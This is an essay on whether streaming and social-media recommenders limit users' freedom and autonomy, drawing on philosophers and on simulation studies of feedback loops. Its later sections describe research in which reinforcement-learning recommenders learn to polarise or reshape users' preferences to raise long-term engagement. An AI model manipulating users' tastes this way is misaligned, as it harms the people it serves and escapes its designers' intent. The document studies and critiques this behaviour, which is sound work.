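Defenders of recommendation point out that the other titles are still available. One search for "mountains" would break the cycle, and the service would adjust its recommendations. This is a good reply to the claim that users cannot leave, but a weaker one to the claim that they will not think of leaving, because people can search only for things they have some idea of.

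The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin pictured freedom as depending on how many doors are open to a person and how far open they are. In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, a 2009 lecture, Pettit used this image to describe three ways one person can interfere with another's choice: locking a door, jamming it or concealing that it exists. A streaming service that carries a film has not locked the door to it, though a tedious search or a buried setting may jam a door slightly. Ranking leaves most of the catalogue out of sight, which looks more like concealment.

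But Berlin was concerned with deliberate interference, and Netflix can leave mountaineering films out of view without planning to hide them. The block that most members use has room for only 25 titles, so any ranking will leave out almost everything. To call this concealment, critics would need further evidence, for example that the company knew a different page would introduce people to more of what they value but rejected it because they would watch less.

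Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher, identifies a different problem in *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015). People normally have some idea of how others see them, and can play along, object or do something unexpected. They are less able to do this when software acts on predictions they cannot see. A viewer who does not know that the service has classified her as a crime drama fan cannot dispute it. She also cannot tell whether mountaineering films are missing because the catalogue has none or because the software predicted she would not be interested. Better explanations and controls would answer much of this objection without making the predictions less accurate.

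Shops and broadcasters have always selected too. In an interview with The Economist, Frischmann grants the general point that civilisations have "re-engineered humanity for millennia". A household with three television channels had far fewer options on any evening than a Netflix member has now. But the neighbours had the same three channels and the newspaper printed the schedules, so people could easily learn what they were missing. A personalised streaming page has no such schedule and changes in response to the viewer, so the limits of its selection are harder to see.

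A service learns from searches and from what other people watch, so the claim that it learns only from its own offers is also too strong. The method that lowered Ben's predicted rating for a spy film after Ana had rated it could also move a mountaineering film up our viewer's page, because people with similar tastes had found it. But the record cannot contain evidence about things that neither she nor anyone like her has tried.

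### A willing stay in a locked room

Even if all of this happens and the viewer is content within a narrow range, that does not settle whether she is less free. Philosophers have long examined this question by considering people who want exactly what a restriction still allows them.

Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to see. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke says the stay is voluntary but the man is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to. Locke does not mention whether the man knows about the lock, and it makes no difference on his account, because he defines liberty as the power to do something or refrain from it as one's mind directs, whatever one prefers.

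Critics can use Locke's example of a man who willingly stays in a locked room to argue that a user's satisfaction does not prove that the user is free. But Locke's definition of freedom also counts against their conclusion. His man could not leave if he tried, whereas the viewer could find mountaineering films if she decided to look for them. It may never occur to her to look, but that is not a restraint in Locke's sense.

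In *The Idea of Justice*, Amartya Sen considers a man named Kim who decides to spend Sunday at home. In one version, he does so freely. In another, he stays at home after thugs threaten him with severe punishment if he goes out. Sen argues that the threat reduces Kim's opportunity even though he gets the outcome he prefers. Kim can still stay at home, but he cannot freely choose to do so, and he cannot go for a walk or change his mind. The thugs have also taken the decision from him, which Sen treats as a separate loss concerning the process of choice.

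This comes closer to what worries critics, because the chance to change one's mind matters even to people who are currently satisfied. The quality of the other options matters too. Sen asks whether Kim had "significant alternatives", so a thousand titles that the viewer would never have cared for add little. Unlike the thugs in Sen's example, the service will not punish the viewer if she changes her mind.

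Berlin's argument concerns wants that change to fit a restriction. Pettit turns it against Thomas Hobbes, who held that a shut door is no impediment to someone who does not want to go through it. Pettit compares Hobbes's view with Berlin's by using probabilities. On Hobbes's view, a person choosing between doors A and B is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

P(chooses A) × P(interference if A) + P(chooses B) × P(interference if B)

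Suppose a guard always blocks door B and never blocks door A. If someone is equally likely to choose either door, the probability that the guard blocks her choice is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If she trains herself to want only A, it falls to 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. She appears to have made herself free, although the guard still blocks B. Berlin thought this absurd, since a prisoner could then gain his freedom by ceasing to want to leave. He concluded that both doors must be open, including the one she does not choose.

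Pettit agrees with Berlin, objecting only that he did not go far enough. If open doors were enough for freedom, someone could make herself free by flattering a powerful doorkeeper into keeping them open, which Pettit finds just as absurd. He thinks she is free only if the doors would stay open even if the doorkeeper turned hostile. A streaming company resembles a doorkeeper because it can rearrange the page, bury the search box or drop titles whenever it likes. But its customers can cancel and switch to a competitor, so it has much less power over them than a doorkeeper whose visitors have nowhere else to go.

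Berlin's guard has shut a door, but a recommender might narrow a user's wants without removing any of her options. In that case, Berlin and Pettit give critics a reason to distrust her contentment, but they don't show that anyone has taken an option away from her. To show that she has lost something, critics would have to object to the way her wants changed, which raises separate questions about manipulation and about which desires are a person's own.

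In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) challenged the idea that people must have alternatives to be responsible for what they do. In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face, and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against him. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

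*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, that Jones did have a slight alternative because he could have given the sign that would have made Black step in. Viewers normally keep far more alternatives than that. A more serious limit is that Frankfurt was arguing against a principle about moral responsibility, not one about free will, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* points out. A viewer can be responsible for choosing a film even if they had too few to choose from.

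Black, in Frankfurt's example, looks like a recommender because he is a skilled predictor who prefers to stay out of sight. But he does not intervene if Jones does what Black wants, whereas a recommender shows its picks before the viewer chooses. Frankfurt's reasoning therefore applies most clearly when the viewer would have watched the same film without the recommendation, and less clearly when the recommendation helped bring about her choice.

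### One film on three screens

Suppose Ruth wants to watch *The Third Man*, and watches it. The screen could have offered her the full catalogue, a shortlist of 25 films with a search box, or *The Third Man* alone, with no search or menu. In the last case she can only play the film or switch off. The table shows what she loses on each account.

| Account | Full catalogue | Personal shortlist with search | Only *The Third Man* |
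|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Nothing | Nothing, if a search would find any film she decided on | The liberty to watch a different film, though she can still refuse this one |
| Sen, narrow view of opportunity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sen, broad view of opportunity | Nothing | Little, unless there are films she would value and cannot readily find | The chance to consider other films, or to change her mind |
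| Berlin | Nothing | Any film that someone has concealed from her | Every other film |
| Pettit | Security, if the service can remove films at will and she has nowhere else to go | The same security, and any film that someone has concealed | Every other film, and security |
| Frankfurt, on responsibility | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Now suppose Ruth sits down with no film in mind. She plays *The Third Man* because it is the only film on the screen, and enjoys it just as much. She is still responsible for pressing play, but the missing alternatives now make a difference to what she does. Sen's narrow view also becomes hard to apply, because Ruth had no plan to compare the outcome with. The entries for Locke and Berlin stay the same, since both philosophers ask what she could have done, whatever she wanted when she sat down.

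Streaming services mostly resemble the shortlist, the case where the answers are conditional. Philosophers can identify the facts those answers depend on, but can't establish them by argument alone.

### What the argument depends on

Confinement is most likely when a recommender is moderately accurate, so that it satisfies people in the moment but cannot predict what else they might come to like. A poor recommender annoys people into looking elsewhere, and an extremely good one would detect when they were ready for something new. Rising accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people are becoming more or less confined.

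How hard it is to leave a service depends on how long it takes to search, how much trouble it is to find a setting, what cancelling costs, and whether there is anywhere different to go. A viewer who can easily quit one service still gains little if every rival would learn the same habits and build the same page. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, worry more about a whole environment that makes people predictable and programmable, which they call "engineered determinism", than about any one service. They want people to have the freedom to be "off" and designers to leave enough slack in technology for different people, and later generations, to pursue different ideas of a good life.

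Frischmann and Selinger compare predictable people with "simple machines", which follow a program, and suggest that if people consistently behave this way, the environment may need examining. Predictability is a sensible reason to investigate, but not proof that behavior has been engineered, since plenty of people eat the same breakfast every day without anyone making them do so.

People learn about films from friends, reviewers and posters on the bus as well as from the home page, and someone who knows that her page is a selection may look beyond it now and then. If a colleague tells our crime-drama viewer about a mountaineering film and she finds it in ten seconds, her narrow page has hardly limited her. But if her colleagues' pages have narrowed in the same way, nobody at work will have seen the film either.

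## Whether a choice shaped by recommendations is still the user's own

When a service changes what a person wants to watch without changing what she can watch, philosophers ask what she thinks of the desire she acted on and how the service influenced it.

Their tests can give different results even in a small case. Joan comes home meaning to watch a documentary about the North Sea flood of 1953. Her streaming service predicts that she will play a thriller instead and puts it at the top of her page. She plays the thriller, enjoys it and goes to bed, although the documentary was in the next row.

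### Desires about desires

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as Joan's desires to watch the thriller and the documentary, from second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example "I want to want to concentrate on my work." Someone with this wish wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

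Frankfurt gives the example of an addict who wants to take a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. If she takes the drug, she acts on a desire of hers, but not the one she wanted to act on. Another addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one she acts on. Frankfurt calls her a wanton.

On this account, whether Joan lost anything by watching the thriller depends on facts that are not in her viewing record. If she has resolved to watch fewer thrillers and wants that resolve to guide her, she is in a mild version of the unwilling addict's position. If she had only loosely planned to watch the documentary and was happy to drop the plan, she has lost nothing. If she has never cared which of her desires she acts on, she lacks what Frankfurt calls freedom of the will, but she already lacked it before the recommendation.

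Frankfurt's account also raises a problem for helpful services. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College teaching page, he writes that a person can feel unfree when her will matches her second-order volitions only by "a happy chance". Had the service put the documentary first, Joan might have watched it simply because it was first. Her will would then have matched her second-order volition, but the service would have brought about the match rather than Joan herself.

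### What a service can learn from a play

Brown builds on Frankfurt to argue that recommenders make it harder for people to be authentic. He treats acting on the desires one endorses as one part of authenticity and understanding oneself as another. Recommenders work against the first part by design, he argues, because they learn from behaviour, and behaviour does not reveal which desires people endorse. When a user scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds, Brown can think of six explanations:

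1. The user enjoys such videos and wants more of them.
2. The video was eye-catching, but the user has no considered preference between the two kinds.
3. It was eye-catching, but the user thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather see more like the one they skipped.
4. The user thinks both kinds a waste of time and wants something else.
5. The user wasn't watching at all, because their spouse had started talking.
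6. The user hated the video and watched it for that reason.

A system that records only the pause cannot tell these apart, so it will probably offer more of the same in every case.

A service can learn from viewing records whether people endorse what they watch only to the extent that those who do behave differently from those who don't. In a hypothetical group of 100 viewers who are shown a thriller, 60 would be glad to watch it and 40 would rather keep to their plans. If 90 per cent of each group play it, 54 glad viewers and 36 reluctant ones do so. Glad viewers are then 60 per cent of those who played it, the same share as in the original 100, so the service has learned nothing about endorsement. If only 45 per cent of the reluctant viewers play it, their number falls to 18 and the glad share rises to 75 per cent.

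Brown claims both that behaviour correlates poorly with second-order desires and that nobody can infer such desires from it. The second claim is harder to defend, because reluctant viewers may stop early or cancel more often than glad ones, and a service could learn something from that. His argument also fits social media feeds, his main subject, better than it fits films, because a twelve-second pause is barely a decision, whereas Joan picked the thriller and watched it to the end.

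Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that people's use differs from their considered wishes. Participants could set limits on their smartphone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People who restrict themselves in this way very likely have a second-order desire to use their phones less. But the experiment did not separate the effects of recommendations from those of everything else that keeps people on their phones.

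### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown argues that friends know only part of a person, and that someone's online behaviour may reveal things they have never told their friends.

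The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people consulting algorithms about their own minds. Doyle thinks that what a person believes and wants is up to her, so she gives something up if she lets a generalisation about similar people settle it. Doyle's example is a wristband that estimates its wearer's mood from their tone of voice. It would be odd for the wearer to give the band's report as the reason for saying they were angry. Brown replies that the recommendations raised a question for House, which she answered herself rather than deferring to the software.

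People can still draw the wrong conclusion from a prompt. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to change this. But the recommendations were based mainly on her address in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, so she may not have the trait she is trying to overcome.

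Milano and colleagues argued that profiles can also help construct a person's identity. Bonicalzi and colleagues share this concern but accept that people often misjudge their own tastes, in which case the profile may be more accurate than their own view. Joan may think of herself as a documentary viewer because she watches two documentaries a year. She would then learn something true about her tastes from the thriller at the top of her page, unless she took it as a reason to give up an ambition she really had.

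### Controls, explanations and their limits

Brown wants users to be able to control recommenders, so that they can act on the desires they endorse. He also wants recommenders to provide explanations, so that users like Farah are not misled. Platforms could survey users about what they want to see, or let them plug in a ranking system from an outside organisation, which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls "middleware". More radically, users could discuss their recommendations with a language model. Joan could mention that she wants to watch more documentaries, and the service would no longer have to rely only on what she has played. Many people ignore the controls that platforms offer now, but Brown points out that those controls are much cruder than the ones he has in mind.

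More control might also prevent discoveries. If Spotify had suggested only what House asked for, she would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown proposes that the system keep making inferences but check them with the user. For example, it could tell her that she often engages with content popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether she wants more. He also wants explanations to specify what "users like you" means. Farah needed to know whether the phrase referred to her behaviour or to her neighbourhood.

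Engineers still cannot explain the most sophisticated recommenders. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that an explanation written to satisfy users may be plausible but not match what the software did. Farah would be better off with no explanation than with an inaccurate one.

*AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy* (del Valle and Lara, 2023) treats autonomy as something to plan for when designing a recommender. It uses a procedural account, in which autonomy depends on how a person arrives at a choice, not on what she chooses. The account has two components, competence (roughly the ability to deliberate and decide) and authenticity. Del Valle and Lara then draw up a value hierarchy, which links a general value to the norms it implies and the features that would satisfy them. For Joan, authenticity might imply that the service should respect plans she has made.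 The service could do this with a "tonight" slot that she fills in the morning and that the software may not move.

Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, considers technical remedies like these necessary but inadequate. He argues that recommenders inherently reduce people to what a system can measure and exploit their weaknesses, so he also calls for regulation and education. His objection to reducing people to measurements is too broad, since a library's lending records reduce readers to lists of loans without obviously harming them. His doubts about technical remedies are more persuasive where a company makes money from the behaviour that a control would reduce.

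### From influence to a loss of liberty

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, writes that nearly all theories of autonomy require liberty, or "independence from controlling influences", and agency, or "capacity for intentional action". He concludes that recommenders deprive users of liberty because they strongly influence what people do. He argues that they often deprive users of agency too, because users do not usually give informed consent and often have to accept a service as it is or go without.

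Neither conclusion follows. An influence can be strong without being controlling. Varshney cites research in which people wrote more briefly and predictably when their devices suggested words, but a writer can ignore a suggested word. To show control, he would need evidence that users could not easily resist the influence, or that it bypassed their judgement. A company may wrong people by not seeking their consent, but this does not remove their agency. Someone who has never read a service's terms can still press play on purpose.

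Bonicalzi and colleagues explain why influence and autonomy are compatible. If autonomy means acting on motives one endorses, the thriller can be Joan's own choice even though the service suggested it, as long as she endorses her motive for choosing it. If autonomy means responding to reasons, the page may have given her a good one, for instance by showing that the thriller was short when she was tired. But she must also be responsive to reasons against the thriller, so that she would at least have reconsidered if she had noticed that the documentary was leaving the service at midnight.

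Both tests are harder to apply when the influence changes a person's values. Bonicalzi and colleagues mention a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which Ann is devoted to her work and Beth is not, until brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now endorses her long hours as sincerely as Ann does, yet the devotion hardly seems her own. If months of recommendations changed what Joan wanted to want, a possibility researchers have explored in mathematical models, she too might endorse the thriller without reservation. Whether that would undermine her autonomy depends partly on how the service changed her.

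Varshney's proposal for measuring autonomy is also hard to reconcile with his charge. He suggests using the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological scale that measures how far people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist outside control. He hopes to design recommenders that respect autonomy by this standard. If that is possible, a recommender can influence people without depriving them of liberty.

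### When influence becomes manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Someone who persuades offers reasons or incentives openly, and someone who coerces leaves no acceptable alternative. In both cases the other person understands what is going on, whereas a manipulator interferes with the decision without that person noticing.

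They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but should not drink. In one version, her friends put fine martinis in front of her. They are tempting her, but she knows it, so they are not manipulating her. In another, friends who know she worries about her weight conspire to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Her friends have manipulated her into this decision, even though she herself considers it the better one.

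Joan's thriller seems comparable to the martini example, since she can see it and roughly guess why it is there. Susser and colleagues take a similar view of Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, much as Netflix lines up episodes. They call this "not an obviously manipulative practice" because drivers may feel pressured but understand what is happening.

Susser and colleagues argue that people need not understand every psychological mechanism that works on them, as long as their ordinary assumptions are reliable. Smokers, for example, assume that health officials put graphic warnings on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials in order to turn smokers into drinkers. Joan assumes that the service put the thriller first because it expected her to like it. She would be wrong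 if the service had chosen that moment to show it because her record showed that she abandons her plans when she is tired.

That version of the case would have all three marks that Susser and colleagues look for in a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits a weakness and it targets an individual. They consider only hiddenness strictly necessary, but worry more about a practice the more precisely it targets someone. Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) gives such targeting its name. A nudge changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or much altering their economic incentives, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. A hypernudge uses software to find otherwise invisible correlations in large amounts of data and steer attention and decisions in the direction its designer prefers. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the same fruit, whereas a service can change what Joan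 sees each time she visits, based on what millions of other people chose. She may well know that the page adapts to her, but she is much less likely to know what it has adapted to.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever the outcome, so the service could have manipulated Joan even if it correctly predicted that she would have picked the thriller anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

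Susser and colleagues' account is harder to apply when nobody planned the influence. They hold that a manipulator must intend to hide what they are doing, but a model trained to increase plays might learn to show thrillers to tired people without anyone at the company realising. They partly address this problem by judging practices instead of individual acts. A practice counts as manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. Rewarding software for plays without ever checking how it gets them might meet that standard.

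Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees exactly what is happening. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to act. Under this definition, a service that picked the image for the thriller only because it drew the most plays would be manipulating Joan even if she knew all about the method. Much ordinary advertising would probably count as manipulation too. Some readers will think this makes the definition too broad, while others will accept it as a criticism of advertising.

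### Friends, critics and families

Nobody forms their tastes alone. If a friend had phoned to recommend the thriller, Joan would still have missed her documentary, and the influence would have seemed ordinary. Families can do far more damage. Brown's own example of an inauthentic life is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. Parents know their children's weak points and do not always admit that they are trying to influence them, so neither targeting nor secrecy is unique to software.

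Bonicalzi and colleagues think recommenders become worrying when they serve someone else's interests at the user's expense. If a friend recommends a series to Joan, the friend gains little when she watches another hour, while a company may gain advertising revenue or a renewed subscription. This is a difference of degree, because people who recommend things also have their own interests, such as a critic's reputation or a parent's hopes for a child.

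Joan could also more easily ask a friend than a recommender why it was suggesting something. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the films recommended to them often featured several Black characters. Netflix said it did not ask users for their race, but Brown notes that nobody can be certain which categories the recommender had relied on. A friend might give a poor or false reason, but Joan could question it.

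She could also tell her friend that she was trying to give up thrillers, and a good friend would stop recommending them. This is harder to express with a recommendation service's usual buttons. A thumbs-down would record that she disliked the film, when her problem is that she likes thrillers too much. This difference may not last, because a service that took spoken or written instructions could let her explain what she wants.

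Better design would do less to address the problem of scale. Someone who manipulates people in person can study and influence only so many of them, as Susser and colleagues point out, whereas a platform can reach billions. One critic's blind spot matters little if readers can turn to other critics, but a company that changes a single ranking rule changes the advice all its users receive.

### Facts that would decide Joan's case

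To test Brown's complaint, researchers could ask viewers, before the home page loaded, what they planned to watch and how they wanted to spend the evening. The next day, they could ask whether the viewers were glad they had watched what they did. If most of those who dropped their plans were glad, the complaint would be much weaker for that service. Asking only afterwards would be a weaker test, since people who have just enjoyed a film may persuade themselves that they wanted it all along.

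In a different experiment, researchers could tell a random half of viewers why the thriller was at the top. If those viewers played it much less often than the other half, the service's influence depended on viewers not knowing the reason, as Susser and colleagues would suspect. If they played it just as often, hiding the reason made little difference, though Klenk could still object to how the company chose the thriller. Researchers could likewise tell half of the viewers that the documentary was about to leave the service, to see whether they responded to a reason for keeping to their plans. Varshney's charge would take longer to test, because researchers would need to give people different recommenders for months and compare their scores on the autonomy scale.

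Only the company could supply some of the facts, such as whether its engineers knew that the software worked best on tired people, and what they did when they found out. If they learned that these viewers regretted the evenings they spent watching, but kept the ranking because it raised viewing hours, the company could no longer compare its recommendations to a good tip from a friend.

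## What mathematical models and simulations show about feedback and changing tastes

A viewing record partly reflects what a service chose to show. When the service uses that record to choose what to show next, its earlier selections influence its later ones. Researchers call this a feedback loop. The loop can mislead the service about what a user wants, or change what the user wants. These effects can look the same in the data because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so researchers have built simulated users whose tastes they can look up at any time.

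### How 55 to 45 becomes 70 to 30

Nadia, an invented viewer, likes comedies slightly more than dramas. When a page has equal numbers of each, she plays a comedy 55 per cent of the time. Her service starts with such a page and, after each round, sets the share of comedies to match their share of her latest plays.

In round 2, the page is therefore 55 per cent comedies. Nadia's mild preference now acts on a page that already leans the same way, so the chance that she plays a comedy is:

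(0.55 × 0.55) ÷ (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45) = 0.60

By round 4, comedies make up 69 per cent of her plays, and anyone reading the record would think she preferred them by about 70 to 30. By round 10 the figure is 88 per cent, although her taste has not changed.

Omar starts with the same taste and the same service, but his taste is easier to influence. After each round, it moves a fifth of the way towards the mix he has just watched. The table gives the percentage of comedies.

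| Round | Nadia's plays | Nadia's taste | Omar's plays | Omar's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 65 | 55 | 66 | 56 |
| 4 | 69 | 55 | 72 | 58 |
| 5 | 73 | 55 | 80 | 61 |

The service could correct its mistake about Nadia if it kept a log of the pages it showed her. In round 4 it showed her comedies and dramas in a ratio of 65 to 35, and she played them in a ratio of 69 to 31. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives roughly 55 to 45 again. The same calculation for Omar gives his current taste, but not what he would have wanted without the service. The service could tell the two viewers apart by giving both of them an evenly mixed page again after round 5. Nadia would go back to playing 55 per cent comedies, while Omar would now play 65 per cent.

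Nadia has lost some option freedom because fewer dramas are easy for her to find. Only Omar's wants have changed, which raises the question of whether his new taste is his own. Real services also learn from other people's viewing and add new titles, and either may slow the feedback loop.

### Users who become alike without being better off

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, like Nadia's. Ten new titles appeared in each round, and every user picked one title they had not yet watched. Users already knew, on average, 98 per cent of the value they would get from a title. But they also favoured titles ranked near the top, and would pick the tenth title over the first only if it looked more than six times as good.

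The simulation compared four common ways of ranking titles, which were by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends had watched, and by matrix factorization. It also included a random order and an ideal order based on users' true tastes. Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of titles both had watched by the number at least one had watched. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33.

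When a system trained only once, users briefly became a little more alike than under the ideal order, then drifted back. When it retrained every round, all four methods made users more alike than their tastes justified, and this effect kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value were generally those whose viewing had converged most with their nearest neighbour's.

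Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, so their result shows that people's viewing can converge while their tastes still differ. The result depends on retraining the system as if users had chosen freely. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for this made users better off and their behaviour less alike, so recommendation does not have to cause the harm seen in this model. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a rebuilt version of the model.

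### When impulses and considered wishes differ

Nadia's example assumes that her plays reflect what she wants from the page in front of her. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan drop that assumption. Users in their model act partly on impulse and partly on considered wishes. The platform tries to give users what they value on reflection, but can observe only their engagement. Any harm therefore comes from the platform misreading users' behaviour.

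In an invented example, the first clip a user watches in a session is worth 5 points to her on reflection, and later clips are worth nothing. Each clip takes time that she values at 1 point. After each clip, there is some chance that she watches another on impulse. Otherwise, she thinks about it and stops.

| Chance of watching another on impulse | Average number of clips | Value of the session |
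|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −5 |

If the platform makes its clips harder to resist, so that the chance of a user giving in to the next one rises from 50 to 75 per cent, sessions become twice as long and lose two thirds of their value. The app is still just worth opening, so a company that tracked only whether people stayed would miss the loss. At 90 per cent the app is no longer worth opening, and a user who realises this deletes it, so her engagement falls from its highest point to zero. In the full model, too, engagement rises steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

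Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform had added a second clip worth 5 points, the user would have stayed longer and been better off. Kleinberg and colleagues work out which kinds of content changes raise engagement without making users happier.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that a recommender might learn to change its users. A system rewarded for each click can gain by making users more predictable, because it can then more easily choose items they will click. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) gives "changing preferences in ways that make users more predictable" as an example of manipulation.

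An example, again with invented numbers, shows when changing a user's tastes would get a service more clicks. Suppose the service shows a user one video per round, and she clicks on half of them. If it showed her irritating videos for five rounds, she would click on only 20 per cent of them, but she would then click on 70 per cent of videos of one kind. Over ten rounds, the service would get 5 clicks by leaving her tastes alone and 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 by changing them. Over twenty rounds, it would get 10 by leaving them alone and 1 + 10.5 = 11.5 by changing them.

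The system therefore needs a long planning horizon, because if it were rewarded only for the next click, it would never show the first irritating video. The user's tastes also have to be changeable, or the five rounds are wasted. The system must also come across this effect while learning. If these conditions hold, the change can happen without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing about it.

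The first condition, that recommenders use reinforcement learning, is realistic. Reinforcement learning trains software to find the actions that earn the most reward over time, and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that platforms including Facebook have started to use it for recommendation. It is much less certain whether real tastes move far enough, and in ways a system could exploit.

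### A simulated system that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a system manipulating users' opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement. To show why this could arise, they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Future clicks therefore depend on interests that the system does not observe but can influence.

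They then built a simulation in which a system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

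The trained system first recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles to left-wing users, which revealed the users' leanings. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on, because seeing them made the users more likely to click on left-wing articles later. The system exploited polarisation with every kind of user except centrists.

Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring her to the limit, they would get 1 click and the remaining twenty left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16.

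Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation as an assumption, citing research on social media, and the system learned to exploit it. They also chose a simple learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy, but the larger systems used in industry may never find that strategy.

There is no easy way to stop a recommendation system from changing users' tastes. Designers could reward the system according to what users would have liked at the start, which would remove the incentive to change their tastes. But if a user became interested in politics on her own, the system would still recommend hardly any political content.

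### Estimating a shift in advance and penalising it

To deal with this problem, Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. A company would first train a model on past pages and choices to infer what users want and how their preferences change. It would then simulate the same users under the new recommender, feeding each simulated choice back into the model.

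The company also needs a way to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare what users watch with the tastes users had at the start and the tastes they would have developed if the pages had been random, rather than trying to define good changes. A penalised system has to score well by both of these as well as by users' current tastes.

One study tested the idea on simulated users who gradually came to like what they expected to be offered. The table gives average scores for what users watched under three systems. The short-sighted system considered only the next choice.

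| System | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scored best on ordinary engagement measures, but what its users watched would have had no value to them at the start. The short-horizon system pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can change people's tastes even when its horizon is too short to give it an incentive to do so.

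Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but the penalty cut engagement by about 30 per cent, to below the short-sighted system's score. Netflix, by comparison, thought a gain of 0.24 per cent worth reporting. If the loss were anywhere near as large on a real service, few companies would accept it voluntarily.

The estimates were also too high for the worst system, a long-horizon system trained on simulated users without a penalty. The estimated total of its three scores was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. The penalised system still scored higher, so a company could have used the estimates to choose between the two but not to judge how much harm to expect.

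Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. Simulated users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so the system was rewarded for moving users toward those tastes. The reference points are also debatable. A penalty for moving users away from their starting tastes might have counted against the series that helped Ellie House understand her sexuality, and showing users random pages also influences them.

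### Knight's model of taste wearing out

These results depend heavily on how tastes respond to repetition. In one of the models in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), people come to like whatever a service shows them, regardless of how they rate it. Engagement can then rise because users' tastes have changed to suit the recommendations. The economist Samsun Knight assumes that repetition eventually makes people like something less.

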